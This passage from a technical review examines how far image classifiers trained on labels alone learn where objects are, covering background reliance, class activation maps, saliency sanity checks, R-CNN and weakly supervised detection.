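| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

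People could name almost everything in the photographs that had been cut into nine pieces and shuffled. This makes it less surprising that networks can too, and suggests that the naming task, more than anything specific to convolution, leaves the arrangement of parts undetermined.

The squares in the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches BagNet uses, yet the ResNet-50 with basic training kept little more than a quarter of its accuracy. BagNet's result shows that small patches contain enough information to classify most photographs, but this ResNet-50 evidently relied on more than that. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may come from the artificial edges between squares.

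A stricter test requires models to use the arrangement of the parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model passes only if it names both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time.

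BagNets passed on 1% to 6% of the pairs and a ResNet-50 on 17%. A vision transformer trained on image labels passed on 24%, while one trained to match images with text passed on 78%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (76% and 75%). Current models therefore differ greatly in how they represent arrangement, and their classification accuracy does not indicate which do it well. The best of the 86 models all learned from something other than category labels alone.

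### How much comes from the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds in photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object's box covered, reached 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this came from the size of the covered box, since a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the same backgrounds.

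In the next test, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a new background. ImageNet classifiers were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers could find some background that made a network name the background's class instead. They also estimate that for about 35% of images, a network needs the background to classify the image correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 82.3% even when the new background came from the object's own class.

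They then trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, which does the same thing as adding lakes without ducks, but more thoroughly. If every background is equally common with all nine classes, a background cue gives each class a one-in-nine chance, and any informative part of the object predicts the class better. The network's accuracy on backgrounds alone was only about 15%. On images with mismatched backgrounds, it was 17 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

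Newer models still use backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models (convolutional networks, transformers and models trained with text) on the full set of 1,000 classes. Removing the background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. With the object removed and the gap filled in, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With objects pasted onto other scenes, every model's accuracy fell by a further 9 to 19 points from the most closely related backgrounds to the least related.

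### Not guaranteed, but often learned

These experiments also show that classifiers depend mainly on the object. In Bersch and colleagues' tests, models lost a modest part of their accuracy without the background and most of it without the object. This is because dogs appear on sofas, beaches and lawns, and sofas also appear with cats and people, so in a large and varied collection, the dog predicts the label better than anything around it. Similarly, a dataset with a thousand classes includes many lakes without ducks, in photographs of ships and pelicans.

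Since convolution preserves rough position, a network that relies on dog patches will tend to have high activations near the dog. In Choe and colleagues' benchmark, activation maps from ordinary ImageNet classifiers gave an acceptable box for 63.5% of images, compared with 52.5% for a fixed guess at the centre.

Varied labels help less with learning an object's extent, and finer labels can make it harder to learn. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, most of them single breeds. If all the breeds had identical legs and were equally common, a patch of leg would score less than 1% for any one breed. Snow could easily score higher for a sled dog. Adding up the scores for all the breeds would make the leg good evidence for "dog" again, but only if someone knows which classes to add. Varied photographs do not help at all with learning the number of objects, since the labels don't record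 it.

The lemma therefore supports the claim that image labels do not guarantee correct localisation. Whether a classifier nevertheless learns where objects are depends on the photographs, the network and the class, so the lemma cannot settle that question. A classifier might locate deer well and tench badly with the same accuracy on both. Good localisation on one dataset also does not guarantee good localisation on another.

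A network may also contain information that it does not use to choose a label. For example, it may encode an object's shape even if other cues decide the label, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. Long and colleagues found information of this kind about position in their keypoint tests.

Bersch and colleagues found something similar in a vision transformer. In some of the images it misclassified, many of the patches in the last layer still indicated the correct object. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-choice class, if the patches supporting it formed a compact cluster, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to tune it. In the clearest correct cases, evidence for the object had spread over most of the picture by the last layer, presumably including many patches that showed only background. This network could therefore name an object correctly and confidently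 while giving a poorer map of where it was. Whether convolutional networks behave the same way is still an open question.

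## Heat maps taken from classifiers

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributes to a classifier's score for a class. When the hottest region for the class "dog" lies on the dog in the image, the classifier appears to have located the dog. Researchers make these maps by hiding parts of the image or by computing them from the network's activations and weights.

### Hiding parts of the image

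The simplest method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. When Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square across the photograph of the Pomeranian and two others, they also recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. For the Pomeranian, that probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. From these three examples they concluded that "the model is localizing the objects within the scene".

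If covering part of the dog with a square lowers the probability of "dog", the score depends on the pixels under the square, so the network is not relying on the background alone. This does not show that the network locates the dog, because it outputs only one probability per trial and the experimenter supplies the square's position. The test would produce a neat heat map of the dog even for a classifier that averages its final feature maps over all positions, although shuffling those positions would not change that classifier's answer.

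Zeiler and Fergus are more careful in the published paper's discussion. They describe the model as highly sensitive to local structure and suggest that such networks could also detect objects if the loss function allowed several objects per image.

In the other two photographs, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer and the classifier depend on different parts of the image. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responds to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest map responds to the people's faces, but the probability of the correct class depends on the dog.

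Occlusion also works badly when an image contains several objects of one class. If either of the two dogs by the cushion is enough for the classifier to answer "dog", hiding one of them may barely lower the score, and the map could then be almost blank over both.

The 2013 version of the paper has another test, which the published version leaves out. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For each image i they calculated how the mask changed the features x in a given layer:

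ε(i) = x(i) − x_masked(i)

They then compared the signs of these changes between every pair of dogs. A low score means hiding the part changed the features in the same direction in different dogs. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. In the seventh layer, all the scores ranged from 0.068 to 0.073.

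Zeiler and Fergus masked parts of dogs' faces and concluded that the fifth layer establishes some correspondence between face parts. However, they used only five dogs, and the left eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places in the picture. Because the fifth layer preserves position, masks in similar places would change many of the same values even if the network had learned nothing about eyes. The keypoint tests by Long and colleagues are better evidence because they scored predicted positions against labelled ones.

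### Class activation maps

Occlusion requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square. A class activation map, or CAM, requires only one run. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and the derivation only changes the order of two sums. Global average pooling first averages each unit's activations f(k, x, y) over the N positions, and the network then adds up the averages with the class weights w(k, c). Adding up the units first gives the same score:

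M(c, x, y) = Σ w(k, c) × f(k, x, y), summed over all units

S(c) = (1/N) × Σ M(c, x, y), summed over all positions

M is the class activation map, and the class score is its average.

Suppose a network has only two units, one for dog faces and one for fur, with weights of 2 and 1 for the class "dog". The final maps are 4 by 4, and the dog fills the first three columns of rows 2 and 3. The face unit has an activation of 4 in row 2, column 3, and 0 everywhere else. The fur unit has an activation of 2 at that position, so the heat map's value is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. All the other values in the heat map come from the fur unit alone, including a 1 in column 4, where there is a shaggy rug.

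| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values add up to 22, so the score for "dog" is 22/16 = 1.375. The map accounts for the whole score, and nearly half of it comes from the position over the face.

Most classifiers of the time ended in fully connected layers, which Zhou and colleagues had to remove. They also removed some convolutional layers, which left maps of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 positions. They then added a new convolutional layer with global average pooling and retrained the networks on ImageNet labels. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

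*Grad-CAM* (2016) removed the need to rebuild the network. It replaces the weight w(k, c) with the average effect of unit k's activations on the class score:

α(k, c) = (1/N) × Σ ∂S(c)/∂f(k, x, y), summed over all positions

The map is then max(0, Σ α(k, c) × f(k, x, y)), where the sum is over all units k. With global average pooling, every derivative equals w(k, c)/N, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map multiplied by a constant, with negative values set to zero. In other networks, the derivatives differ between positions, and averaging them discards those differences.

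### From a map to a box

Zhou and colleagues turned a map into a box by keeping every position above 20% of the map's maximum, taking the largest connected region and drawing the tightest box around it. The box depends heavily on the threshold, even for the small map above.

| Threshold | Size of the box | IoU with the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the maximum | 1 position | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 20% | 2 by 2 positions | 4/6 = 0.67 |
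| 5% | 2 by 4 positions | 6/8 = 0.75 |

No threshold separates the dog exactly from the background, because its hindquarters and the rug have the same value. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) shows that the box also depends on the threshold in radar images. For one object, a threshold of 45% gave a good box, 30% took in too much background, and higher thresholds covered only part of the object. The best threshold also varied from image to image.

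Because the procedure keeps only the largest region, it returns one box per class. In an image of three dogs, if one stands apart from the other two, it gets no box. One could draw a box around every region instead, but two touching dogs would usually still form a single region.

Zhou and colleagues tested their boxes on ImageNet's localisation task, with five guesses per image. The best of their networks was a modified GoogLeNet.

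| Network | Labels used in training | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with CAM | Image labels | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM, several boxes per class | Image labels | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Boxes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Boxes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Boxes | 26.7% |

Zhou and colleagues call their 37.1% remarkably close to AlexNet's 34.2%. They reached it by submitting both a tight and a loose box for each of the two likeliest classes, which gave them two chances to get the object's extent right. AlexNet was also an older network and worse at naming objects. The fairer comparison is with GoogLeNet trained on boxes, and they acknowledge that this gap is still large.

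The CAM network failed to name the object correctly in 13.2% of the validation images and failed at localisation in 43.0%. In about 30% of images it had the right name but the wrong box, compared with about one in six for the 2012 winner. The result is still striking because the network had never been trained on boxes.

The network's design affected localisation somewhat. The original GoogLeNet, whose maps were coarser at 7 by 7 positions, classified better than the modified version but failed at localisation in 49.3% of images. Replacing average pooling with max pooling in the modified version raised its localisation error from 43.0% to 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues had expected this, because every informative part of an object raises an average, while only the strongest part affects a maximum.

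### Progress that came from the threshold

Over the next few years, researchers tried to make the maps cover more of the object. Some hid random patches of the training images or erased the strongest responses, so the network had to learn from other parts. The best reported share of images given both the correct class and a correct box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

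Choe and colleagues found that most of this progress was illusory. They compared plain CAM with five later methods, using three networks and three datasets, and tuned every method on the same small set of labelled images. They scored the map for the correct class, so classification errors did not affect the results. For ImageNet and CUB, the score was the percentage of images whose predicted box reached an IoU of 0.5, using the heat-map threshold that worked best for each method. OpenImages has object outlines, so they used average precision over pixels for that dataset.

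| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob at the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.7 |
| Plain CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek, the best later method | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Network trained on a few labelled images per class | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

(The paper lists the blob's mean as 52.3, but the blob's three scores average 52.7.) Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches during training, beat plain CAM by 0.2 points. The other four methods ranged from 0.1 points better than CAM to 1.1 points worse.

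The earlier gains came partly from the threshold. Suppose a new method only takes the square root of every value in the dog map above. The maximum falls from 10 to 3.16, so the threshold, set at 20% of the maximum, falls from 2 to 0.63. All seven positions with a response now pass, and the IoU rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The order of the positions has not changed, so the new map contains no more information about the dog than the old one. With the best threshold for each, both maps score 0.75.

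Choe and colleagues show this with an image of a duck. The CAM map peaks on the duck's face, while two later methods spread the response over its body, but the best boxes from all three are about equally good. They also found that some researchers had chosen thresholds by looking at a few results, and that others had tuned their methods on the test images. Both practices use location information that the image labels do not provide.

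If tuning requires some labelled images anyway, one can train on them instead. The last row of the table shows the results, with 10 images per class for ImageNet and about five for CUB. CUB is the extreme case, because one labelled image for each of its 200 species already provides 200 examples of a bird. Having only bird pictures hurts CAM, since nothing in the labels penalises a response to branches or sky. The methods did worse than the blob at the centre in 66% of the tuning runs on CUB.

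The results on ImageNet are more favourable to the classifier. The network trained on labelled images needed 8 to 10 images per class (8,000 to 10,000 in all) to overtake CAM. The classifier had evidently learned a good deal about where objects are from image labels, though this test involved locating only one object per image.

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) combines the two kinds of label. An ordinary classifier's maps scored 0.588 on a stricter version of this benchmark, which averages over three IoU thresholds. Adding boxes for all the training images raised the score to 0.663. Adding them for only 400 images, a tenth of the total, raised it to 0.631, which is more than half of that gain.

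### The head and the rest of the dog

In Zhou and colleagues' own examples, the maps tend to miss parts of the object. The map for a briard, a French sheepdog, highlights the head, and the map for a barbell highlights the plates. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. Highlighting these parts is useful for telling classes apart, but a detection box has to cover the whole object, including the dog's legs.

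*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) measured how much of each object the maps cover, using outlines instead of boxes. On the PASCAL VOC training images, plain CAM reached a mean IoU of 46.5% and Region-CAM reached 60.1%. On COCO, where scenes are more crowded, the figures were 20.2% and 36.4%.

Lowering the threshold does not recover the missing parts. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *CREAM*, plotted the values of CAM maps inside and outside the object. High values came almost entirely from the most distinctive parts, such as a bird's head, while the bird's body and the background had the same low values. The same is true of the hindquarters and the rug in the small example.

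Both methods found the missing parts by using the network's features differently. Xu and colleagues keep a typical feature pattern for each class's objects and another for its backgrounds. They then check which pattern each position resembles more, instead of measuring how much it adds to the class score. This raised the average score from 61.2 to 67.0 on threshold-free measures like those of Choe and colleagues, so there has been progress since 2020. Cai and Abhayaratne group positions with similar features in the network's earlier layers, then average the evidence for the class within each group.

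*MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) changed even less. It kept a trained classifier's feature maps and adjusted only the weights that combine them, with penalties for responding to the background and for leaving out parts of the object. Compared with plain CAM, the share of correct boxes rose by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4.8 to 12.8 on CUB, depending on the network. All three papers therefore suggest that a classifier's feature maps contain more information about an object's extent than the class score uses. None of the three methods needs boxes for training, but each adds an assumption about what objects look like. One such assumption, that similar neighbouring positions belong together, would tend to merge two dogs of the same colour.

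Heat maps can cover too much as well as too little. Wang and colleagues found that VGG-16 tends to respond to one part of the object, while the maps of MobileNet, a small network for phones, can spread over the background and even fill the whole picture. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger networks do not consistently produce better-placed maps.

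Researchers also use heat maps for two different purposes, explanation and localisation. As an explanation, a map should show what the classifier used. If the classifier recognised a dog by its head, the map should cover only the head, and covering the whole dog would be misleading. For localisation, the map should cover the whole dog even if the classifier used only the head. A method that improves the bounding boxes may therefore be a worse guide to what the classifier itself has found.

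### Does the map depend on the network at all?

Some heat maps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both tests.

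Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. It traces the gradient back to the pixels but sets negative values to zero along the way, much like Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps to get sharper detail, also failed.

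Two other methods gave mixed results. They multiply the gradient by the pixel values, or do something similar, so the picture itself shows through. The shape of a bird was still visible in the maps after several layers had been randomized. The absolute values also remained similar, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which a person looking at the maps could easily have missed.

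Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no training and no network. The two looked strikingly similar. An edge detector can outline a dog on a plain lawn well, so a map that fits the dog is not by itself evidence that the classifier has located it.

*FedXCrop* (2026) tested heat maps from a crop-disease classifier on 40 images of apple leaves by randomising the classifier's layers, starting with the final one. After the final layer was randomised, the new Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and this fell below 0.2 as earlier layers were randomised. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 after the last block of features was also randomised. Yet SmoothGrad's maps pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's did. According to the paper,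 much of SmoothGrad's map comes from the structure of the image, so its better localisation is weaker evidence of what the classifier learned.

Methods that divide the picture into patches of similar colour have the same weakness. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, on 565 ImageNet photographs. Randomising VGG-16's weights changed the maps' ranking of pixels considerably, but a measure of their edges and shapes still showed a correlation of about 0.86. The patches come from the image, so changing the network does not alter their outlines. Region-CAM takes its groups from early layers, which respond mainly to edges and colours, so some of its outlines might also remain when later layers are randomised.

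*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. When a picture has only one object, a method has little else to highlight, so a map that stays the same for a random network is harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the tests, for randomising the last layer first.

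*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still be useless for a given task. To locate objects with a map, one would also need to know that a hot region lies over the pixels that produced it.

### Heat where the network cannot look

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier that provably ignores part of the picture. They took a network similar to VGG-16 and permanently zeroed all the weights connecting the lower part of its last feature maps to the next layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

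They then made 200 test pictures, each with two animals of the same kind, one above the other, so that the lower animal was largely in the blind area. Seven of the eight CAM methods they tried highlighted the blind area to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means no heat in the blind area, Grad-CAM scored about 22 and the worst method scored more than 50. Heat spread evenly over the whole picture would score 49, so Grad-CAM put less heat in the blind area than elsewhere, but far more than the correct amount, which is zero.

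The cause is the averaging step in Grad-CAM. If a unit for dog faces helps the classifier in the upper part of the picture, it gets a positive weight, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the unit's entire map. The heat map then also highlights a face in the blind area. This cannot happen with global average pooling, because every position has the same weight.

A map that puts heat on the lower animal is wrong as an explanation of the classifier's answer, but it is the more useful map for finding both animals. It shows where the units respond, even where the rest of the network doesn't use those responses, so it can mark an object that played no part in the classification.

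HiResCAM, the one method without this fault, multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of an average derivative. Its maps had no heat in the blind area, but they were blank over the lower 61% of the picture, when only the lowest 24% had no influence on the score. The pixels in between affect the score through activations higher up, whose receptive fields reach down to them. So even an exact account of which activations the classifier uses does not show which pixels produced them, and the same is true of CAM.

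### Chest X-rays

In medicine, a misplaced heat map could send a doctor to the wrong part of an image. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* describes a ResNet-34 trained only to classify whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. Chest radiology experts outlined the affected area in 20 randomly chosen images, and the CAM regions matched their outlines with an average IoU of 0.82. That is far above the 0.47 for plain CAM on PASCAL VOC, but 20 images is a very small sample. Lungs also lie in much the same place in every chest X-ray, so the natural baseline is a fixed guess, like the blob at the image centre in Choe and colleagues' benchmark.

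Much like BagNet, *MedicalPatchNet* avoids the problem of distant pixels by classifying each patch of an X-ray separately and averaging the results. However, this prevents the network from comparing the left lung with the right.

The measured accuracy of X-ray heat maps also depends on the scoring method. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) found that the same heat-map threshold can produce boxes of different sizes for different methods, so it compared methods at equal box area. On CheXlocalize, one of its two X-ray collections, its new method beat all three competitors at IoU thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 with every classifier tested. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, its advantage over CAM was not consistent.

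The new method multiplies the classifier's map by a second map made without any labels. Replacing the second map with one derived from labels lowered the score by 0.143 at the 0.25 threshold and by 0.047 at 0.5. The two maps also differed in resolution, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the result resembles those of Region-CAM and CREAM, in which the outline of an object also came from a source other than the class score.

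A box that passes only at a threshold of 0.1 may be enough to direct a radiologist's attention to the right area, but not to measure how far a disease has spread or to count separate lesions.

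## Detectors built on classification features

Building a detector from a classifier's features directly tests how much information those features contain. Researchers can start with a network trained on image labels, add one component at a time and measure how much each one raises the detection score. R-CNN, the network with the text and dog-face units shown earlier, is a well-documented case because *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* reports scores for most of its stages.

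### R-CNN step by step

R-CNN detects objects in five steps:

1. A separate algorithm, selective search, proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object of any kind.
2. The system stretches the contents of each box to 227 by 227 pixels and runs them through an AlexNet, which turns them into 4,096 numbers.
3. For each class, a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of those numbers as the box's score.
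4. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, separately for each class.
5. A linear regression model predicts a better-fitting box from the features of the last convolutional layer.

The first step, which proposes boxes, does much of the localization. On PASCAL VOC, about 98% of the objects have at least one proposal with an IoU of 0.5 or more, so an acceptable box nearly always exists before the network runs. The proposals also provide separate boxes for separate objects. The network then only has to classify 2,000 small pictures, which is close to what it learned to do on ImageNet.

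The table shows how scores on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose. The first row gives the score of the deformable part model, a leading detector of the time that used hand-designed features.

| System | mAP |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.7 |
| R-CNN with unchanged ImageNet features | 46.2 |
| The same, with the network trained further on boxes | 54.2 |
| The same, with box regression | 58.5 |
| The same, with VGG-16 in place of AlexNet | 66.0 |

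Features that had never been trained on boxes therefore beat the older detector by 12.5 points. The linear classifiers on top of them were trained on boxes, but they could only use information that a weighted sum of the features can extract. On VOC 2010, an earlier system that applied hand-designed features to proposals from the same algorithm reached 35.1 mAP, while R-CNN reached 50.2 without box regression. Most of that difference must come from the features, although R-CNN's features had been trained further on boxes for this result.

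The contribution of the region proposals is harder to measure. Girshick and colleagues compare R-CNN, which scored 58.5 on VOC 2007, with a network that predicted boxes directly and scored 30.5. On ImageNet's 200-class detection benchmark, R-CNN scored 31.4 and OverFeat, which slides windows over the image, scored 24.3. These systems also differed in other ways, so the gaps show only roughly how much the proposals helped.

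Further training on boxes brought the largest gain of any step, 8 points. In this training, a proposal counts as an example of a class if its IoU with a labelled object is at least 0.5, and as background otherwise, so the head box in the garden photograph, with an IoU of 0.12, would count as background. A classifier trained on image labels learns that a dog's head is excellent evidence for "dog", but R-CNN has to learn to reject a box around the head alone.

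The linear classifiers are also trained to reject boxes that cover only a small part of an object, with boxes below an overlap cut-off of 0.3 counted as negative examples. Lowering the cut-off to 0, so that no box touching the object counted as a negative example, reduced the score by 4 points. Raising it to 0.5 reduced the score by 5, presumably because the classifiers then had to reject many boxes that covered much of the object. The score therefore depends a good deal on how training treats partial boxes, an issue that doesn't arise when the labels apply to whole images.

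Further training helped less with convolutional features than with features from the layers above. It raised the score by 3.1 points, from 44.2 to 47.3, with features from the last convolutional layer, and by 9.5 points with features from the last fully connected layer. Girshick and colleagues infer that the convolutional features are general and that most of the improvement comes from learning better classifiers on top of them.

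Box regression added about 4 points with either network. A similar regressor tripled the score in the study of object parts, where the starting boxes were squares of a fixed size. R-CNN's boxes needed less correction because selective search had already fitted them to the image.

R-CNN also needs the suppression of duplicates, because several of the 2,000 proposals will usually fit the same dog well.

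Even so, R-CNN's most common serious error was a badly placed box. Compared with the deformable part model, far more of its high-scoring false positives were loose or duplicate boxes on the right object, and fewer were confusions with the background or another class. Girshick and colleagues think this probably results from the region proposals and from the tolerance to position that the network learned from classifying whole images. They did not test the second explanation separately, but it is consistent with a network that recognises objects better than it locates their edges.

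### Moving the steps into the network

Later detectors moved these steps into the network one by one. *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2017) describes Fast R-CNN, which runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and then pools the features inside each proposal. One output layer classifies the proposal, another adjusts its box, and a single loss trains both. Its successor, Faster R-CNN, also generates the proposals with a small convolutional network. Single-stage detectors such as the YOLO family drop the separate proposal stage and predict classes and boxes directly from positions on the feature maps. All of these detectors use labelled boxes to train the layers that locate objects, so a high score no longer shows how much classification contributed.

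Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used Fast R-CNN to detect object parts, and found that a part's own appearance was often not enough to identify it. For example, a dark round patch could be a wheel on a car but not on a dog. Part detection improved by 5 mAP when they added the surrounding object's class and appearance, and where its parts usually lie.

### A point on the object

Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, asked how far one can get without any boxes. They kept the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet fixed and trained new layers on top, using only lists of the objects in each photograph. The network slides over the image and produces a map of scores for every class. The highest value on the map becomes the image's score for that class:

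S(c) = max over all positions (x, y) of M(c, x, y)

Training finds the position in a photograph where the "motorbike" score is highest, then raises that score if the photograph contains a motorbike and lowers it if not. The position may be wrong even when the photograph contains a motorbike, but Oquab and colleagues expected such mistakes to matter little, because wrong positions should have less in common across photographs than right ones.

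To test the result, they took the position of the highest score for each class and counted it as correct if it fell inside a labelled box of that class or within 18 pixels of one. They then computed average precision from these points. For comparison, they reduced R-CNN's output to the centre of its most confident box.

| Method | PASCAL VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on image labels | 74.5 | 41.2 |
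| Same network, told during training where the objects are | 72.3 | 42.9 |
| Same class scores, point always at the image centre | 50.9 | 19.1 |
| R-CNN, centre of its best box | 74.8 | – |

On this measure, image labels were about as good as boxes. The large drop for the image centre shows that the network did not rely only on how people frame photographs. But the test requires only one point per class, so it doesn't measure most of what R-CNN was built to do.

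The scores fell sharply when the researchers asked for boxes. They added up the network's scores inside selective search proposals and measured ordinary detection on PASCAL VOC:

| Required IoU | mAP |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.5 |
| 0.3 | 27.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 |

The network often chose a box in the right area but of the wrong size. Oquab and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network concentrates on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller, and because its training did not search for the best scale. They also scored proposals in a simple way, so 11.7 is a weak lower limit on what training with image labels can achieve.

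Some objects had good class scores but badly placed points. A baseball field makes a bat or a glove likely, so the network could classify these objects from the scene without locating them. Training with object locations helped with several small items of sports equipment like these.

### Training a detector from image labels

Weakly supervised detection tries to get from points to boxes, still without labelled boxes. Most methods start from a design called WSDDN. Like R-CNN, it takes proposals from a separate algorithm, but it gives each proposal two numbers for every class. Write a(r, c) and b(r, c) for the network's two outputs for proposal r and class c. Then:

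s(r, c) = exp(a(r, c)) / Σ exp(a(r, j)), summed over all classes j

w(r, c) = exp(b(r, c)) / Σ exp(b(q, c)), summed over all proposals q

image score(c) = Σ s(r, c) × w(r, c), summed over all proposals r

The first number indicates which class the proposal looks like, and the second indicates how much the proposal counts compared with the others. Training compares only the image score with the image's label. At test time, s × w is the confidence of each box.

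A detector trained with this formula can miss part of an object, or whole objects. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and s is 0.95 for a box around its head and 0.80 for a box around the whole animal and some carpet. Putting all the weight on the head gives an image score of 0.95, and putting it all on the whole cat gives 0.80, so training favours the head. Because the weights add up to 1, three equally clear cats give the same image score whether the weight is shared among them or falls on one, so finding the other two does not lower the loss.

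*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) also describes how filters constrained only by the classification loss tend to respond to the most distinctive part of an object or to its background.

Many later methods train the detector on labels derived from its own predictions. *Multiple Instance Detection Network with Online Instance Classifier Refinement* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) added a series of classifiers to the network. Each classifier's high-scoring proposals, and the proposals that overlap them, are used as examples of the class to train the next classifier. This method, known as OICR, can extend a good initial detection to neighbouring boxes that fit the object better, but it can also reinforce a bad one.

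*Dual-Thresholded Heatmap-Guided Proposal Clustering and Negative Certainty Supervision with Enhanced Base Network* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) lists AP by class for many of these methods on PASCAL VOC 2007. The table compares three of them, including the group's own DANCE, with R-CNN. The last three classes before the mean have highly distinctive heads or faces.

| Detector | Bus | Motorbike | Cat | Dog | Person | Mean of 20 classes |
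|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSDDN | 64.5 | 55.6 | 42.6 | 38.2 | 9.4 | 34.8 |
| OICR | 65.1 | 65.5 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| DANCE | 71.2 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 52.9 | 58.5 |
| R-CNN, trained with boxes | 75.1 | 73.1 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 64.2 | 66.0 |

Self-teaching raised the mean by more than 6 points but made the detector much worse at cats and dogs. AP alone does not show where the wrong boxes were, but a detector that boxes heads would produce this pattern. A bus has no part that identifies it as well as a cat's face identifies a cat. In Guo and colleagues' examples of people, OICR's boxes often contain only a head, a hand or a torso. They add that clothes make people especially difficult, because a shirt and trousers of different colours divide the body into separate regions.

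### How DANCE narrows the gap

DANCE gets the missing extent from heat maps like the class activation maps described earlier. A low threshold on the map (0.3) covers the whole object but merges neighbours of the same class, while a high threshold (0.8) separates neighbours but shrinks each region to its most distinctive part. Guo and colleagues use both thresholds to choose among the proposals, so that the final boxes can cover whole objects and still separate them. Training directly on boxes from the best single threshold gave 57.0 mAP, and choosing proposals with both thresholds gave 58.5.

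The quality of the heat map matters more than the second threshold. Without heat maps, DANCE scored 46.4. Plain CAM raised this to 49.6, the best of the earlier heat maps tested raised it to 55.9, and S2C raised it to 58.5. S2C improves its maps with segments from SAM, a general segmentation model trained on a huge collection of object masks. The 58.5 therefore depends partly on knowledge of object outlines that did not come from image labels.

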